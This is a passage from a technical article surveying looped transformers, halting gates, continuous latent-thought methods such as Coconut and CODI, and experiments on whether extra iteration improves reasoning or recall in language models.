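Ouro's halting component, which Zhu and colleagues call an exit gate, computes stopping probabilities with PonderNet's formula and assigns the remaining probability to the fourth and last loop. The user picks a threshold q, and the model exits at the first loop where the accumulated probability reaches q, rather than at a randomly drawn loop. With the halting values from the table, q = 0.3 gives an exit at loop 2, q = 0.5 at loop 3 and q = 0.9 at loop 4. So even here, thinking time depends on both the probabilities learned in training and the user's threshold.

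Zhu and colleagues trained the gate in two stages. During pretraining, its probabilities weighted the errors of the four loops, as in PonderNet. This tends to push all the probability onto the last loop. Later loops usually make better predictions, so the gate shifts probability towards them, which gives them more training and improves them further. To prevent this, the loss rewards the gate for keeping its probabilities spread out.

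In the second stage, they froze the language model and trained only the gate, giving it a target based on how much each loop reduced the prediction error. If I is that reduction (counted as zero when the error rises), the target probability of continuing is

w = σ(50 · (I − 0.005))

An improvement of 0.1 gives a target of 0.99, so the gate should almost certainly continue. Zhu and colleagues describe a target near 0 as the signal to exit, but the formula can't produce a target that low. With no improvement, the target w is σ(−0.25), or about 0.44, so a gate that matched its target would give only a 56% chance of exit after a useless loop. After one, two and three useless loops in a row, the accumulated exit probability would be 56%, 81% and 92%, so a user who set q at 0.9 would wait for all three.

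Pagadala points out that the code released with Ouro never skips a loop. It runs all four at every token position, finds the first one whose accumulated probability reaches q, and applies the readout to the state from that loop. The gate therefore saves no computation and only selects which loop's state produces the output. This complicates the question of what the model knows in one pass, because it computes four loops but its output may reflect only two.

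### Do the gates stop at the right time?

Zhu and colleagues tested their gate on MMLU, a multi-subject multiple-choice exam. At an average of 2.5 loops, the fully trained gate reached 66% accuracy, and the gate from pretraining alone reached about 64%. The fully trained gate needed its own training stage, but it beat a simple convergence test, which exits when the hidden state moves less than a set distance, by only one or two points.

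*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) investigates why learned gates don't do better. It points out that a gate like Ouro's determines when to exit, but during pretraining it also weights the errors, which affects how much each loop learns to make a usable prediction. If a gated model does badly, either function could be the cause.

To separate them, Popescu and colleagues trained small looped transformers on arithmetic expressions modulo 23, with up to ten operations and at most six loops. Some models had learned gates. The others had no gate and were trained with a loss whose fixed weights favoured the early loops. After training, the gateless models were given a simple rule to exit when the gap between the scores of the two likeliest answers was large enough. They needed 1.38 loops on average to reach 95% accuracy, while models with the simplest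 gates needed 2.80 and models with more complex gates needed 3.58. The gateless models reached 98% with 1.5 loops, but none of the gated models in that comparison reached 98%. The comparison favoured the gated models, since they could use whichever value of β worked best.

The gates did respond to difficulty, giving longer expressions a higher probability of a late exit. The problem was in the states available to them. Popescu and colleagues froze the trained models and fitted new gates on top. On a model trained with fixed weights, a new gate nearly matched the final loop's accuracy while exiting much earlier. On a model trained jointly with a gate, a new gate did no better than the original. I read this as fairly strong evidence about small models on one kind of puzzle. Popescu and colleagues found a similar pattern for parity.

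They couldn't repeat the experiment on Ouro without retraining it. Instead, they compared its existing gate with simple rules across two model sizes and six benchmarks, choosing the thresholds on separate questions. The best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five of the twelve comparisons, used fewer loops in seven, and did both in three. On HellaSwag, the smaller Ouro scored 72.8% with the gate at 3.94 loops and 72.9% with a simple rule at 3.13. On OpenBookQA, the larger one scored 43.4% with the gate and 41.6% with a simple rule that used over one loop fewer. Many of these differences are small, and each comes from a single run, so the gate looks about as good as a simple rule.

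Other evidence suggests that Ouro's gate stops too late. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) recorded the model's most likely next token after every iteration. In Ouro and two other looped models, 76–89% of the tokens in generated answers had settled on their final value after the first iteration. Ouro's gate fired 3.2 to 4.1 iterations after that point, so on average it exited later than the four loops Ouro trained with (the study ran six). *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) likewise found that the most likely token after the third loop already matches the final one for 92% of tokens in Wikipedia text.

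Some of that delay is unavoidable. A token counts as settled if its prediction never changes again, and nobody can know that at the first iteration without running the rest. Exiting every token early would lower accuracy. The smaller Ouro scores 41% on MMLU with one loop and 67% with four, so the minority of predictions that change must matter a great deal, and a good gate has to identify those tokens.

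Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, found a different reason for late stopping in models they trained from scratch with a limit of eight iterations. In one model with 370 million parameters, the gate's probabilities implied an average of 3.74 iterations, but tokens ran for an average of 7.76 when each stopped once 90% of its probability had accumulated. The worked example shows how this can happen. If the limit is four steps and the last one takes all the leftover probability, the expected stopping time is about 2.9 steps, but only 0.622 of the probability has accumulated before the last step, so a 90% rule runs all four.

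Wu and colleagues traced the problem to a training loss that, like Graves's method, scores only a weighted blend of the states. Reading a single state instead of the blend made predictions worse by about 0.2 bits per byte of text, most of the gap between their smallest model (140 million parameters) and their largest (1.3 billion). In these models, no single iteration gives the same prediction as the blend. Scoring every iteration separately fixed this, but only with a strong prior towards early stopping. Even then, processing 32 sequences together took 4.40 iterations per pass when the average token needed 2.83, because a batch has to run until its slowest token stops.

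The way the threshold is chosen can also change which halting rule looks best. Pagadala compared Ouro's gate with a separately trained probe, a small classifier that predicts whether the answer will change in later loops. Both had to stay within one percentage point of the accuracy of four full loops. When the threshold only had to keep the average loss on the development data below that limit, the gate saved more loops on the test questions. When it also had to keep a cautious upper estimate of the loss below the limit, the probe saved more. The probe did no measurably better than an untrained rule that compares the predictions of successive loops.

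Thresholds that worked on the development questions didn't always work on new ones. On Social IQa, a benchmark of questions about social situations that wasn't used to choose the thresholds, the probe stopped the loop early on most questions, and accuracy was 3.26 points lower than with four loops. So on at least three questions in every hundred, the model would have chosen the right answer if it had kept going, without any more forward passes.

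## How can hidden vectors take the place of written reasoning?

A looped transformer extends its thinking time by repeating layers at a token position. Another approach uses an ordinary transformer that still reasons step by step, as in a written chain of thought, but without words. At each step, the model takes its last hidden state as its next input instead of turning it into a token. A hidden state used this way is called a continuous thought.

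### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, called their version Coconut, for "chain of continuous thought". A special marker token after the question opens latent mode, and a second marker closes it. If h is the last hidden state at the current position, the next input is

- the embedding of the chosen token, in ordinary text
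- h itself, in latent mode

where an embedding is the vector that the model looks up for a token. The two vectors have the same length, so the swap needs no new parts.

Latent mode needs a stopping rule. Hao and colleagues tried a small classifier that determines from each thought whether to stop, and also tried a fixed number of thoughts. The two methods worked about equally well, so the researchers used the fixed number in most experiments.

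Nobody can write down the correct hidden vector for a reasoning step, so the model needs some other way to learn. Hao and colleagues started from written solutions and replaced the steps a few at a time. Take a problem with three written steps, and two continuous thoughts for each step replaced. The model first learns to write all three steps. In the next stage it produces two thoughts and writes steps two and three, then four thoughts and step three, and finally six thoughts and only the answer. At every stage the loss is

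L = −Σ log P(next token | question, thoughts, earlier text)

and the sum covers only the written steps that remain and the answer. The thoughts have no target of their own. Training pushes them towards whatever makes the later text easier to predict, which need not be a compressed copy of the missing step.

With n thoughts, the model needs n + 1 forward passes, because each thought depends on the one before it and the remaining text takes one more pass. These passes can't run in parallel, so training is slow.

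### What the thoughts added

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. GSM8K is the set of grade-school math problems on which Geiping and colleagues tested Huginn. ProsQA is a logic test Hao and colleagues built, in which the model has to find a path through linked statements of the form "every A is a B". The table gives accuracy, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets.

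| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% (25.0) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| Answer only | 16.5% (2.2) | 76.7% (8.2) |
| Answer only, with pause tokens | 16.4% (2.2) | 75.9% (8.2) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 97.0% (14.2) |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4% (8.2) | 76.1% (14.2) |
| Stages, with pause tokens in place of thoughts | 24.1% (2.2) | 96.6% (8.2) |
| Stages, with nothing in place of the steps | 21.6% (2.3) | 95.5% (8.2) |

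A pause token is a special token with no meaning, which gives the model an extra position to compute at before it answers.

On ProsQA, most of the large advantage of continuous thoughts over written ones comes from the staged training. A model that went through the same stages with nothing in place of the missing steps scored 95.5%. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that computing capacity may not be the bottleneck on this test. GSM8K gives better evidence that the thoughts themselves help. Coconut beat the staged model with pause tokens by ten points on that test, though both had the same number of extra positions. Feeding the state back lets each position build on the finished result of the last one, which pause tokens don't allow. Coconut still trailed written reasoning by almost nine points.

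On ProsQA, Hao and colleagues also ended latent mode early, after a set number of thoughts, and looked at which concept the model would write next. In one example, the most likely concept after the first thought had a probability of 0.33. After the second thought, the model gave a probability of 0.87 to a concept that branched off a different one. They interpret this as a breadth-first search, in which the model keeps several paths open and narrows them later. A separate test is needed to show whether the thoughts cause the right answers.

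The "tokens generated" counts in the table appear to include Coconut's continuous thoughts but not pause tokens. Coconut's count on GSM8K is exactly six higher than the answer-only model's, which matches its six continuous thoughts. The models with pause tokens also used six extra positions, but their count is the same as the answer-only model's.

### CODI: matching a model that writes its steps

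Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, blamed Coconut's gap on its stages. If the model forgets something or learns it badly at one stage, the error carries over to the next. They trained in a single stage instead, with one model in two roles. As the teacher, the model reads a question, writes out the steps and gives the answer. As the student, it produces six continuous thoughts and then answers. A small added network adjusts each thought before it goes back in as input. The loss has three parts:

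L = L_teacher + L_student + γ · L_match

The first two are ordinary prediction errors, on the teacher's steps and answer and on the student's answer. The third compares the two roles at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:", just before the answer:

L_match = (1/M) · Σ |h_teacher − h_student|

The sum runs over the M layers, and h is the hidden state at that colon. Training adjusts only the student's hidden state, not the teacher's. The teacher's state at the colon already draws on all the written steps, so the student learns to reach a similar state without writing any. Coconut trains its thoughts only through the text that follows them, while CODI also trains them to bring the student closer to the teacher's state after the written reasoning. Neither method specifies what any single thought should contain.

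Removing the matching term cut accuracy on GSM8K from 43.7% to 24.5%. Shen and colleagues also left the last written step out of the teacher's text, because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from that step, and its state at the colon would hold little of the reasoning. Keeping the last step lowered accuracy to 31.7%.

On GPT-2, CODI reached 43.7% accuracy, close to the 44.1% that the same model reached with written steps, and it took 0.062 seconds per problem instead of 0.17. On a Llama model with a billion parameters, the gap was wider, with 55.6% for CODI and 61.6% for written steps. Accuracy peaked at six latent thoughts for both CODI and Coconut, which Shen and colleagues attribute to the small number of steps that most of these problems need.

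They also checked whether the thoughts are just shorthand for words. Applying the readout to CODI's thoughts often gives intermediate results such as "20" or "7", so they trained GPT-2 to write out those results as its chain of thought. It scored 34.0%, or 35.7% with the arithmetic operators added, well below CODI. The vectors may therefore hold more than the readout shows, although CODI was also trained with a teacher, which could explain some of the gap.

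Both methods were first tried on small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) has since reproduced them on a 4-billion-parameter model to study what each thought contributes.

### Sampling many lines of thought

A simple way to make written reasoning more accurate is to sample many chains of thought for one question, then take the most common answer or have a second model, called a reward model, pick the best chain. Coconut produces the same thoughts every time it is given the same question, so there are no alternative chains to choose from.

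*Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (Wang, Vu and colleagues, 2025) got around this by using dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's values, only while the model produced its thoughts. On GSM8K, a single sample was right 31.1% of the time, slightly less often than Coconut without dropout. With 32 samples, at least one was right for 44.4% of the problems, a higher rate than written reasoning on the same base model.

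Picking the right sample was much harder. Majority voting over 32 samples gave 32.2%, because the most common wrong answer appeared more often on average than the right one. The best reward model reached 33.4% with 16 samples, while a perfect choice among them would have given 42.6%. Wang, Vu and colleagues had to build their reward models on Coconut itself, since no other model can interpret its vectors. When the one that graded individual thoughts labeled a thought correct, it was right only 42% of the time. Correct and incorrect thoughts had almost the same geometry, probably because nothing in Coconut's training separates them. For this one small model at least, the usual ways of choosing among samples mostly fail on continuous thoughts, although sampling itself works.

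Reinforcement learning has a related problem. The common algorithms need the probability of each output the model generated, but a vector computed deterministically from the previous one has no such probability. Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, dealt with this by storing the vectors and computing probabilities only for the written tokens. Their agents, which have 4 to 14 billion parameters, write ordinary text when they call tools and use continuous thoughts in between. The model enters latent mode by writing a marker and leaves when its adjusted hidden state is closer to the closing marker's embedding than to any other token's, so the number of thoughts isn't fixed in advance.

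### Along the sequence or in depth

Continuous thoughts and looped layers both send a result from a late layer back to an early one without writing it down, but they leave different traces. In the locker example, each model can follow four slips in one trip through its layers, and the trail from locker 3 has eight. A Coconut-style model with one thought reaches locker 2 on its first pass, and its last hidden state holds that result. On the second pass, the model reads this state together with the closing marker, follows the other four slips, and outputs "12".

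| Model | Forward passes | Written tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer with written steps | 2 | 2 |
| Coconut-style model | 2 | 1 |
| Looped transformer | 1 | 1 |

The working definition of knowledge allowed a budget of either b forward passes or b written tokens. The choice hardly matters for an ordinary transformer, but it does for Coconut, which knows the answer with a budget of one written token but not with a budget of one forward pass.

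The two methods also pass different things from one step to the next. Each iteration of a looped transformer replaces the state at the same position with a new one. When the model reads the prompt, each iteration does this at every prompt position at once. A continuous thought is a single vector added at a new position, so the sequence grows by one position per thought, as it would with written tokens. Earlier thoughts stay in place, and later steps can attend to them.

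However, the number of thoughts can exceed the number of passes used to compute them. *MIRAGE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that operate a phone from screenshots and reason in continuous thoughts. Filling nine thoughts one after another would take nine passes, plus a tenth for the action. *MIRAGE* instead starts all nine from the same learned vector and updates them together in rounds, computing each thought from the previous round's versions of the thoughts before it. After three rounds, the first three thoughts are exactly what the slower method would have given, and the other six are approximations. The number of rounds therefore limits the length of the chain of computation through the nine thoughts.

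### What a token and a vector can carry

A token chosen from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries at most log₂(200,000) bits, or about 17.6. A hidden vector of 4,096 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, carries at most 65,536 bits, about 3,700 times as much. A chain of 100 written tokens carries at most about 1,760 bits, under 3% of the vector's maximum.

These are upper bounds, and the amount a model uses is surely far lower, because many slightly different vectors lead to the same answer. When Wang, Vu and colleagues replaced 20% of each Coconut thought with random noise, the share of problems with a right answer among five samples fell only from 39.2% to 38.7%, so the fine detail in the numbers can't have mattered much. Pure noise cut the share to 12.6%.

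The bounds also apply only to what returns to the first layer. Higher layers can still attend to the vectors saved at earlier positions, so a later pass has access to much more information from an earlier pass than its token.

How much a token's limited capacity matters depends on the problem. In the locker puzzle, the model has to pass on one of sixteen lockers, which takes 4 bits, plus the number of slips left. One token holds that easily, so a continuous thought saves the model from writing but doesn't let it pass on anything a token couldn't. A model that follows the trails from all sixteen lockers at once has to pass on 64 bits, which takes at least four tokens or a small part of one vector. Coconut's apparent breadth-first search also keeps several possibilities open at once.

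### Forms in between

A pause token is the same whatever the model has computed so far, so it feeds no results back into the model. The model can process any fixed number of pause tokens in the same pass as the question, which gives it more room for parallel computation but no longer chain of steps. Including them in a token count therefore overstates how far the model could have reasoned in sequence. Hao and colleagues report that in 2023 Sachin Goyal and his colleagues improved a model's results on a range of tasks by scattering pause tokens through its pretraining text. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, do the same job with ordinary symbols and help mainly on problems that split into many parallel parts.

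A model can write out its reasoning in invented tokens instead of words. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) adds a reserved set of new tokens, named with letters, to a model's vocabulary. Between an opening and a closing marker, the model can choose only from this set. The tokens mean nothing at first, so training starts with random strings of them. The model sees the question, a written solution and the string, but it can't attend to the solution while it learns to produce the answer. Anything useful in the solution therefore has to reach the answer through the hidden states at the invented tokens. Next, the model generates strings from the question alone and trains on those. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards strings that lead to good answers.

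Ramji and colleagues report results comparable to written reasoning with up to 11.6 times fewer reasoning tokens. Each invented token still counts as a token, since it takes a position and a forward pass, as a written word does. But a person can't read these tokens, and one may stand for several sentences of ordinary reasoning. Ten of them therefore represent a different amount of thinking from ten written words, even within the same model.

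The full-bandwidth transformer goes on writing ordinary text and sends the hidden state back alongside it. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, combine the two at each step:

next input = (W·h) ⊙ σ(G·e)

Here h is the previous position's last hidden state, e is the embedding of the token just chosen, W and G are learned matrices, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The token therefore filters the hidden state. This step adds less than 1% to the computation per token. Each token still takes one pass through the layers, so the longest chain of computation grows no faster with the number of tokens than before.

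The hidden channel seems to help. Wang, Cai and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. After instruction tuning, one of these scored 67.9% on GSM8K with the channel off and 71.0% with it on, using the same weights. An ordinary model trained on the same number of tokens scored 68.4%, and one trained on a trillion tokens scored 70.1%. On a harder set of math problems, the channel didn't consistently help the untuned models. In some tests the models wrote shorter solutions with the channel on, presumably because they didn't need to write down everything they had worked out. This effect was weaker after instruction tuning or when the prompt included worked examples. Wang, Cai and colleagues note that their method makes a written chain of thought harder to monitor.

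The last hidden state may not be the best one to send back. In *Attention Latent Feedback*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared sources in two models made of blocks of layers, and the best were block 7 of 8 in one and block 8 of 10 in the other. They attribute this to the last state being specialised for choosing the next token, which the next position receives anyway. That may not apply to Coconut, which doesn't pass on a token in latent mode. The paper's design lets every part of a layer read the previous position's outputs from its own depth upwards. It beat the full-bandwidth design at all three model sizes tested, and it raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on seventeen benchmarks from 45.1% to 47.0%.

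| Method | What returns to the first layer | New position per step | New forward pass per step | Does a count of written tokens register the thinking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | One token | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Looped transformer | The states at the positions being processed | No | No | No |
| Coconut and CODI | One hidden state | Yes | Yes | Only if thoughts count as tokens |
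| Pause and filler tokens | Nothing | Yes | No, if their number is fixed | Only if they are included, and not as serial steps |
| Invented tokens | One token from a reserved set | Yes | Yes | Yes, but one token may stand for much more than a word |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | One token and one hidden state | Yes | Yes | The steps, but not what the hidden state carries |

The full-bandwidth transformer can also run through the prompt again before it writes anything, with the hidden states from the previous run mixed into the input. One extra run raised its GSM8K score from 71.0% to 71.8%. Users can choose any number of extra runs, and the number of written tokens doesn't reflect how many they chose.

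## Does more iteration give a model new knowledge or better use of what it has?

Running the same layers again adds no parameters, so the extra iterations can only work with the facts already in the weights and the text of the question. They can still produce conclusions that the model never stored. In the locker puzzle, what each slip says is a stored fact, and the model must combine eight of these facts to work out where the trail ends. People who build looped models often claim that looping helps models reach such conclusions but adds no facts. Small controlled experiments support this claim fairly well. Results from language models fit it less well, partly because recalling a fact can also take several iterations.

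### Counting stored facts

Zhu and colleagues, who built Ouro, used invented biographies to measure how much information models store. Each biography gave attributes such as a birth date, a university and an employer, all drawn at random from fixed lists. Nothing else in the data predicts these attributes, so a model has to memorise them, and recording one person's attributes takes about 47.6 bits. The team trained models with 1 to 40 million parameters on up to 500,000 people, showed them each biography 1,000 times, and used the prediction errors to calculate how many bits each model had stored. A model that had learned only the year of someone's birth got partial credit.

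Models stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they ran their layers once or four times. At that rate, 10 million parameters hold the attributes of roughly 420,000 people. The models are tiny, but the test is clean because it measures only memory.

### Combining facts

Zhu and colleagues then tried a task that needs few facts but a lot of combining. The models had to work out expressions such as (a × b) + (c − d), keeping only the remainder after division by 23, and give the answer at once. This requires only 1,587 arithmetic facts (three operations on 23 × 23 pairs of numbers). The table below gives percentage accuracy for expressions of three lengths. Guessing would score about 4%.

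| Distinct layers | Times run | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 21.5 | 8.4 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 98.1 | 96.3 | 78.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 75.4 | 29.8 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 97.9 | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| 6 | 1 | 84.7 | 59.5 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 2 | 93.4 | 88.5 | 35.1 |
| 12 | 1 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 34.8 |

Looping always beat running the same layers once. On the longest expressions, three layers run four times also beat twelve distinct layers by a wide margin, with the same amount of computation and a quarter of the parameters. Each result is the best of three runs on a fixed training budget, so the twelve-layer model may not have finished learning. Zhu and colleagues suspect something similar, since a looped model has to learn the procedure only once, while an ordinary one has to learn it separately at each depth where it needs it.

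Zhu and colleagues' experiment with chained questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of A?" also suggests faster learning. The invented world had 500 people and 20 relations, which gave 800,000 possible questions that chain three facts. A six-layer model run four times needed fewer distinct training questions to answer unseen ones correctly than the same model run once. It also learned faster than an ordinary 24-layer model that used the same amount of computation, though they warn that they may not have tuned the 24-layer model well enough.

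Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, separated storing facts from reasoning with them more cleanly. They trained models on 40,000 invented facts linking 2,000 entities, and on 273,600 questions that chain two facts, like asking for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". These questions used only 95% of the facts. The test questions chained facts from the other 5%, which the models had learned individually but never had to combine.

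A four-layer model run once got none of the test questions right. The same model run twice answered many of them after about 7,000 passes through the training data, and with four runs it needed about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer model, which does as much computation as four layers run twice, never got any right, however long it trained.

To see why, Kohli and colleagues applied the readout to the hidden states after each layer. On the test questions, the ordinary model found the middle entity in the chain (John Lennon, in the example) but failed to look up the second fact. That lookup has to happen in the later layers, and nothing in training pushed the model to store these particular facts there. A looped model runs the same layers again, so it can use a fact stored anywhere in the block for the second step.

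So the ordinary model knows each of the two facts at b = 1 but not the answer that follows from them. Presumably it could still reach the answer at b = 2 by writing "John Lennon" and reading the name back in, as the first model does with locker 2.

### Longer chains than in training

In a second experiment, Kohli and colleagues trained models on chains of two facts, then added chains one fact longer each time a model reached 95% accuracy on unseen questions of the current length. A four-layer block trained with 6 iterations learned chains of up to 13 facts, and one trained with 8 learned chains of up to 16. None of the models did well on chains longer than those they had learned when run for the same number of iterations as in training. With more iterations at test time, the same two models could handle chains of up to 17 and 24 facts, respectively.

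The 8-iteration model had also seen longer chains in training, which might explain its lead. When all models were trained on chains of at most 12 facts, the 6-iteration model extended to chains of 14 and the 8-iteration model to chains of 19. Models trained with four iterations or fewer gained nothing from running longer, and too many iterations eventually lowered the accuracy of the others. Within those limits, whether the same weights produce the answer to a 20-fact question depends on how many iterations the experimenter chooses to run after training.

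Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, found the same kind of extension on a graph task, where a model must determine whether one point can be reached from another. Ordinary models of fixed depth barely got past the sizes they had trained on. Chen also found that scoring every iteration during training, which many looped models do, consistently hurt extension to larger sizes in all but the narrower networks. On two other tasks, nested logic and relational text, the looped model only came within two points of ordinary models with 4 to 6.4 times as many parameters.

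### Depth without new parameters

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) tests how closely a block of k layers run L times can match an ordinary model with k × L distinct layers. The repeated block came very close on small problems that need a long chain of steps but few facts. When adding 32 three-digit numbers, a single layer scored 0%, a single layer trained to run 12 times scored 99.6%, and twelve distinct layers scored 100%. On symbolic versions of school maths problems, one layer scored 24.5%, while one layer run eight times and eight distinct layers both scored 73.2%.

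They then trained language models on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text and compared them on four groups of tests. Closed-book questions ask for facts with no supporting text, while open-book questions come with a passage that contains the answer. The "reasoning primitives" are puzzles such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?", which need no outside knowledge. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, except for perplexity, where lower is better.

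| Distinct layers × runs | Perplexity | Closed-book | Open-book | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 × 1 | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 × 1 | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 12 × 2 | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 4 × 1 | 10.12 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 9.7 | 19.4 |
| 4 × 6 | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

The looped models did better than the 24-layer model on the puzzles with a fraction of its parameters, but worse on closed-book facts and perplexity. This is what one would expect if parameters store facts and depth enables reasoning.

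However, looping also raised the four-layer model's closed-book score from 1.8% to 6.7%, which is hard to explain if extra iterations don't help with facts at all. Zhu and colleagues' result suggests that looping didn't let the model store more facts. It probably helped because four layers are too few to interpret a real trivia question and then find the fact, whereas the invented biographies always used a handful of fixed sentence patterns.

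Saunshi and colleagues also got the benefit without a loop, by keeping all 24 layers distinct but adding a training penalty that made each group of four layers resemble the next. Their best version raised the maths score from 29.3% to 36.4% and the closed-book score from 11.2% to 12.5%, with perplexity unchanged. So the advantage in reasoning seems to come largely from repeating similar operations at different depths, which an ordinary transformer can learn to do if training encourages it.

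### Huginn by type of task

Geiping and colleagues tested Huginn on a range of standard benchmarks. The scores below are percentages.

| Test | Guessing | 4 iterations | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science facts) | 25 | 80.0 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| ARC easy set (science questions) | 25 | 49.1 | 65.1 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 25 | 43.5 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
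| PIQA (physical common sense) | 50 | 65.0 | 73.5 | 75.8 | 76.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 31.3 | 31.4 |

SciQ accuracy is close to its maximum after 8 iterations, while MMLU accuracy doesn't rise clearly above chance until 16. Almost nothing improves between 16 and 32.

SciQ mostly tests simple recall. When Huginn's training went from 180 billion to 800 billion tokens, its SciQ score with 32 iterations rose from 80.6% to 93.5%, while its score with one iteration fell from 54.1% to 47.1%. After one iteration, Huginn can't produce what it learned about science in that period. So what it knows at b = 1 depends on the number of iterations for plain facts as well as for chains like the locker trail.

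Geiping and colleagues also trained an ordinary model with the same number of parameters on the same 180 billion tokens. On GSM8K, with worked examples in the prompt, it scored 1.8% and Huginn scored 9.0%. Huginn led by 2.2 points on the ARC challenge set and 7.4 on SciQ, although Geiping and colleagues say its lead was especially large on harder tests such as the ARC challenge set and smaller on SciQ. GSM8K is the clearest evidence that looping helps most with reasoning, though Huginn also used several times as much computation per token.

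### Equal computation

Geiping and colleagues report results for an ordinary model that took about as much computation to train as Huginn. This model was an OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters, and like Huginn it had trained on 800 billion tokens.

| Test | Huginn, 3.5 billion parameters | OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 31.4 | 59.5 |
| ARC challenge set | 38.2 | 54.7 |
| GSM8K, with worked examples | 32.6 | 26.8 |
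| MATH | 12.6 | 5.7 |
| MathQA (multiple-choice maths) | 26.6 | 33.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 23.2 | 17.7 |

The larger model is far ahead on knowledge-heavy tests, and Huginn does better on most of the maths and programming tests. This fits the claim quite well, but the two models trained on different text, and a training mixture with more mathematics or code could produce the same pattern. Geiping and colleagues say that a precise comparison at equal computation still has to be done.

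Zhu and colleagues trained looped and ordinary models of several sizes on the same 20 billion tokens. Each ordinary model had as many distinct layers as its looped counterpart ran in total, counting repeats. Averaged over six benchmarks, the ordinary models scored higher at every size, by 1.5 to 2.3 points against models that ran two loops and by 2.5 to 3.9 points against models that ran four. These benchmarks contain little multi-step reasoning, which is where a looped model should do best. On tests like these, a looped model is preferable when memory is limited, but not when computing time is the only constraint.

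Zhu and colleagues also looked at how much Ouro gains from looping in each of the 57 subjects of MMLU, and they highlight the largest and smallest gains. Between one loop and four, accuracy rose from 31% to 79% in elementary mathematics and from 24% to 58% in formal logic, but only from 36% to 39% in "global facts" and from 44% to 50% in virology. They take this as confirmation that loops help with reasoning and not with recall.

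The other subjects on the list fit this pattern less well. High school geography went from 44% to 82%, high school government and politics from 39% to 80%, and world religions from 42% to 73%, though all three depend mainly on remembered facts. Abstract algebra rose only from 27% to 36%. Part of the reason for the large gains must be that one loop is a poor baseline. Ouro learned to spread its computation over four loops, so its state after the first is unfinished even for a question about capital cities. These figures show that the later loops matter a great deal, but they don't separate gains in reasoning from gains in recall.

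### What more depth makes possible

Theorists have asked what a transformer could compute with ideal weights, whether or not training would find them. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal compare a transformer with a fixed number of layers to one whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, so that doubling the input adds a constant number of layers. The second transformer can decide whether two points in an arbitrarily large network are connected, even if it just repeats the same layers. Under standard conjectures, a fixed-depth transformer cannot do this.

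Zhu and colleagues prove a similar result in which the weights hold part of the network and the prompt supplies the rest. Their construction keeps a table of which points can reach which. The first loop fills in every direct link, and each later loop joins pairs of known paths end to end, so the length of path it covers at least doubles every time. If D is the longest shortest path between any two connected points, the number of loops needed is

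1 + ⌈log₂ D⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Eight slips in a row take 4 loops, and a path of 1,000 links takes 11. This is the shortcut that the two models in the locker puzzle hadn't learned.

The saving is only in serial steps. The model must update the whole table in every loop, and its hidden states must grow with the number of points. The proof also lets each position attend to later ones, which language models can't do, and uses a hard on-off threshold in place of the usual normalisation. Zhu and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't explain why Ouro does well.

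Written steps also add computing power. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a transformer can follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as tracking the parity of a long string, if it can write a number of steps proportional to the input length. With polynomially many steps, it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Saunshi and colleagues proved that a looped transformer can, in principle, simulate T written steps with T loops.

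### Do hidden steps lose precision?

Written steps may have an advantage that these theorems ignore. Choosing a token rounds the hidden state off, because many slightly different states lead to the same word, and the next step starts again from that exact word. A continuous thought goes back in with all its small errors. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, try to turn this into a limit on hidden reasoning. If each step adds random noise of size σ to each of the d numbers in the state, and the model's step function multiplies existing errors by L, they give the expected squared error after M steps as

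d·σ² · (1 − L^(2M)) / (1 − L²)

After six thoughts with L = 1.1, the squared error is about 10 times what a single step adds. With L = 0.9, it is under 4 times that amount, and it stays below about 5.3 times no matter how many steps follow.

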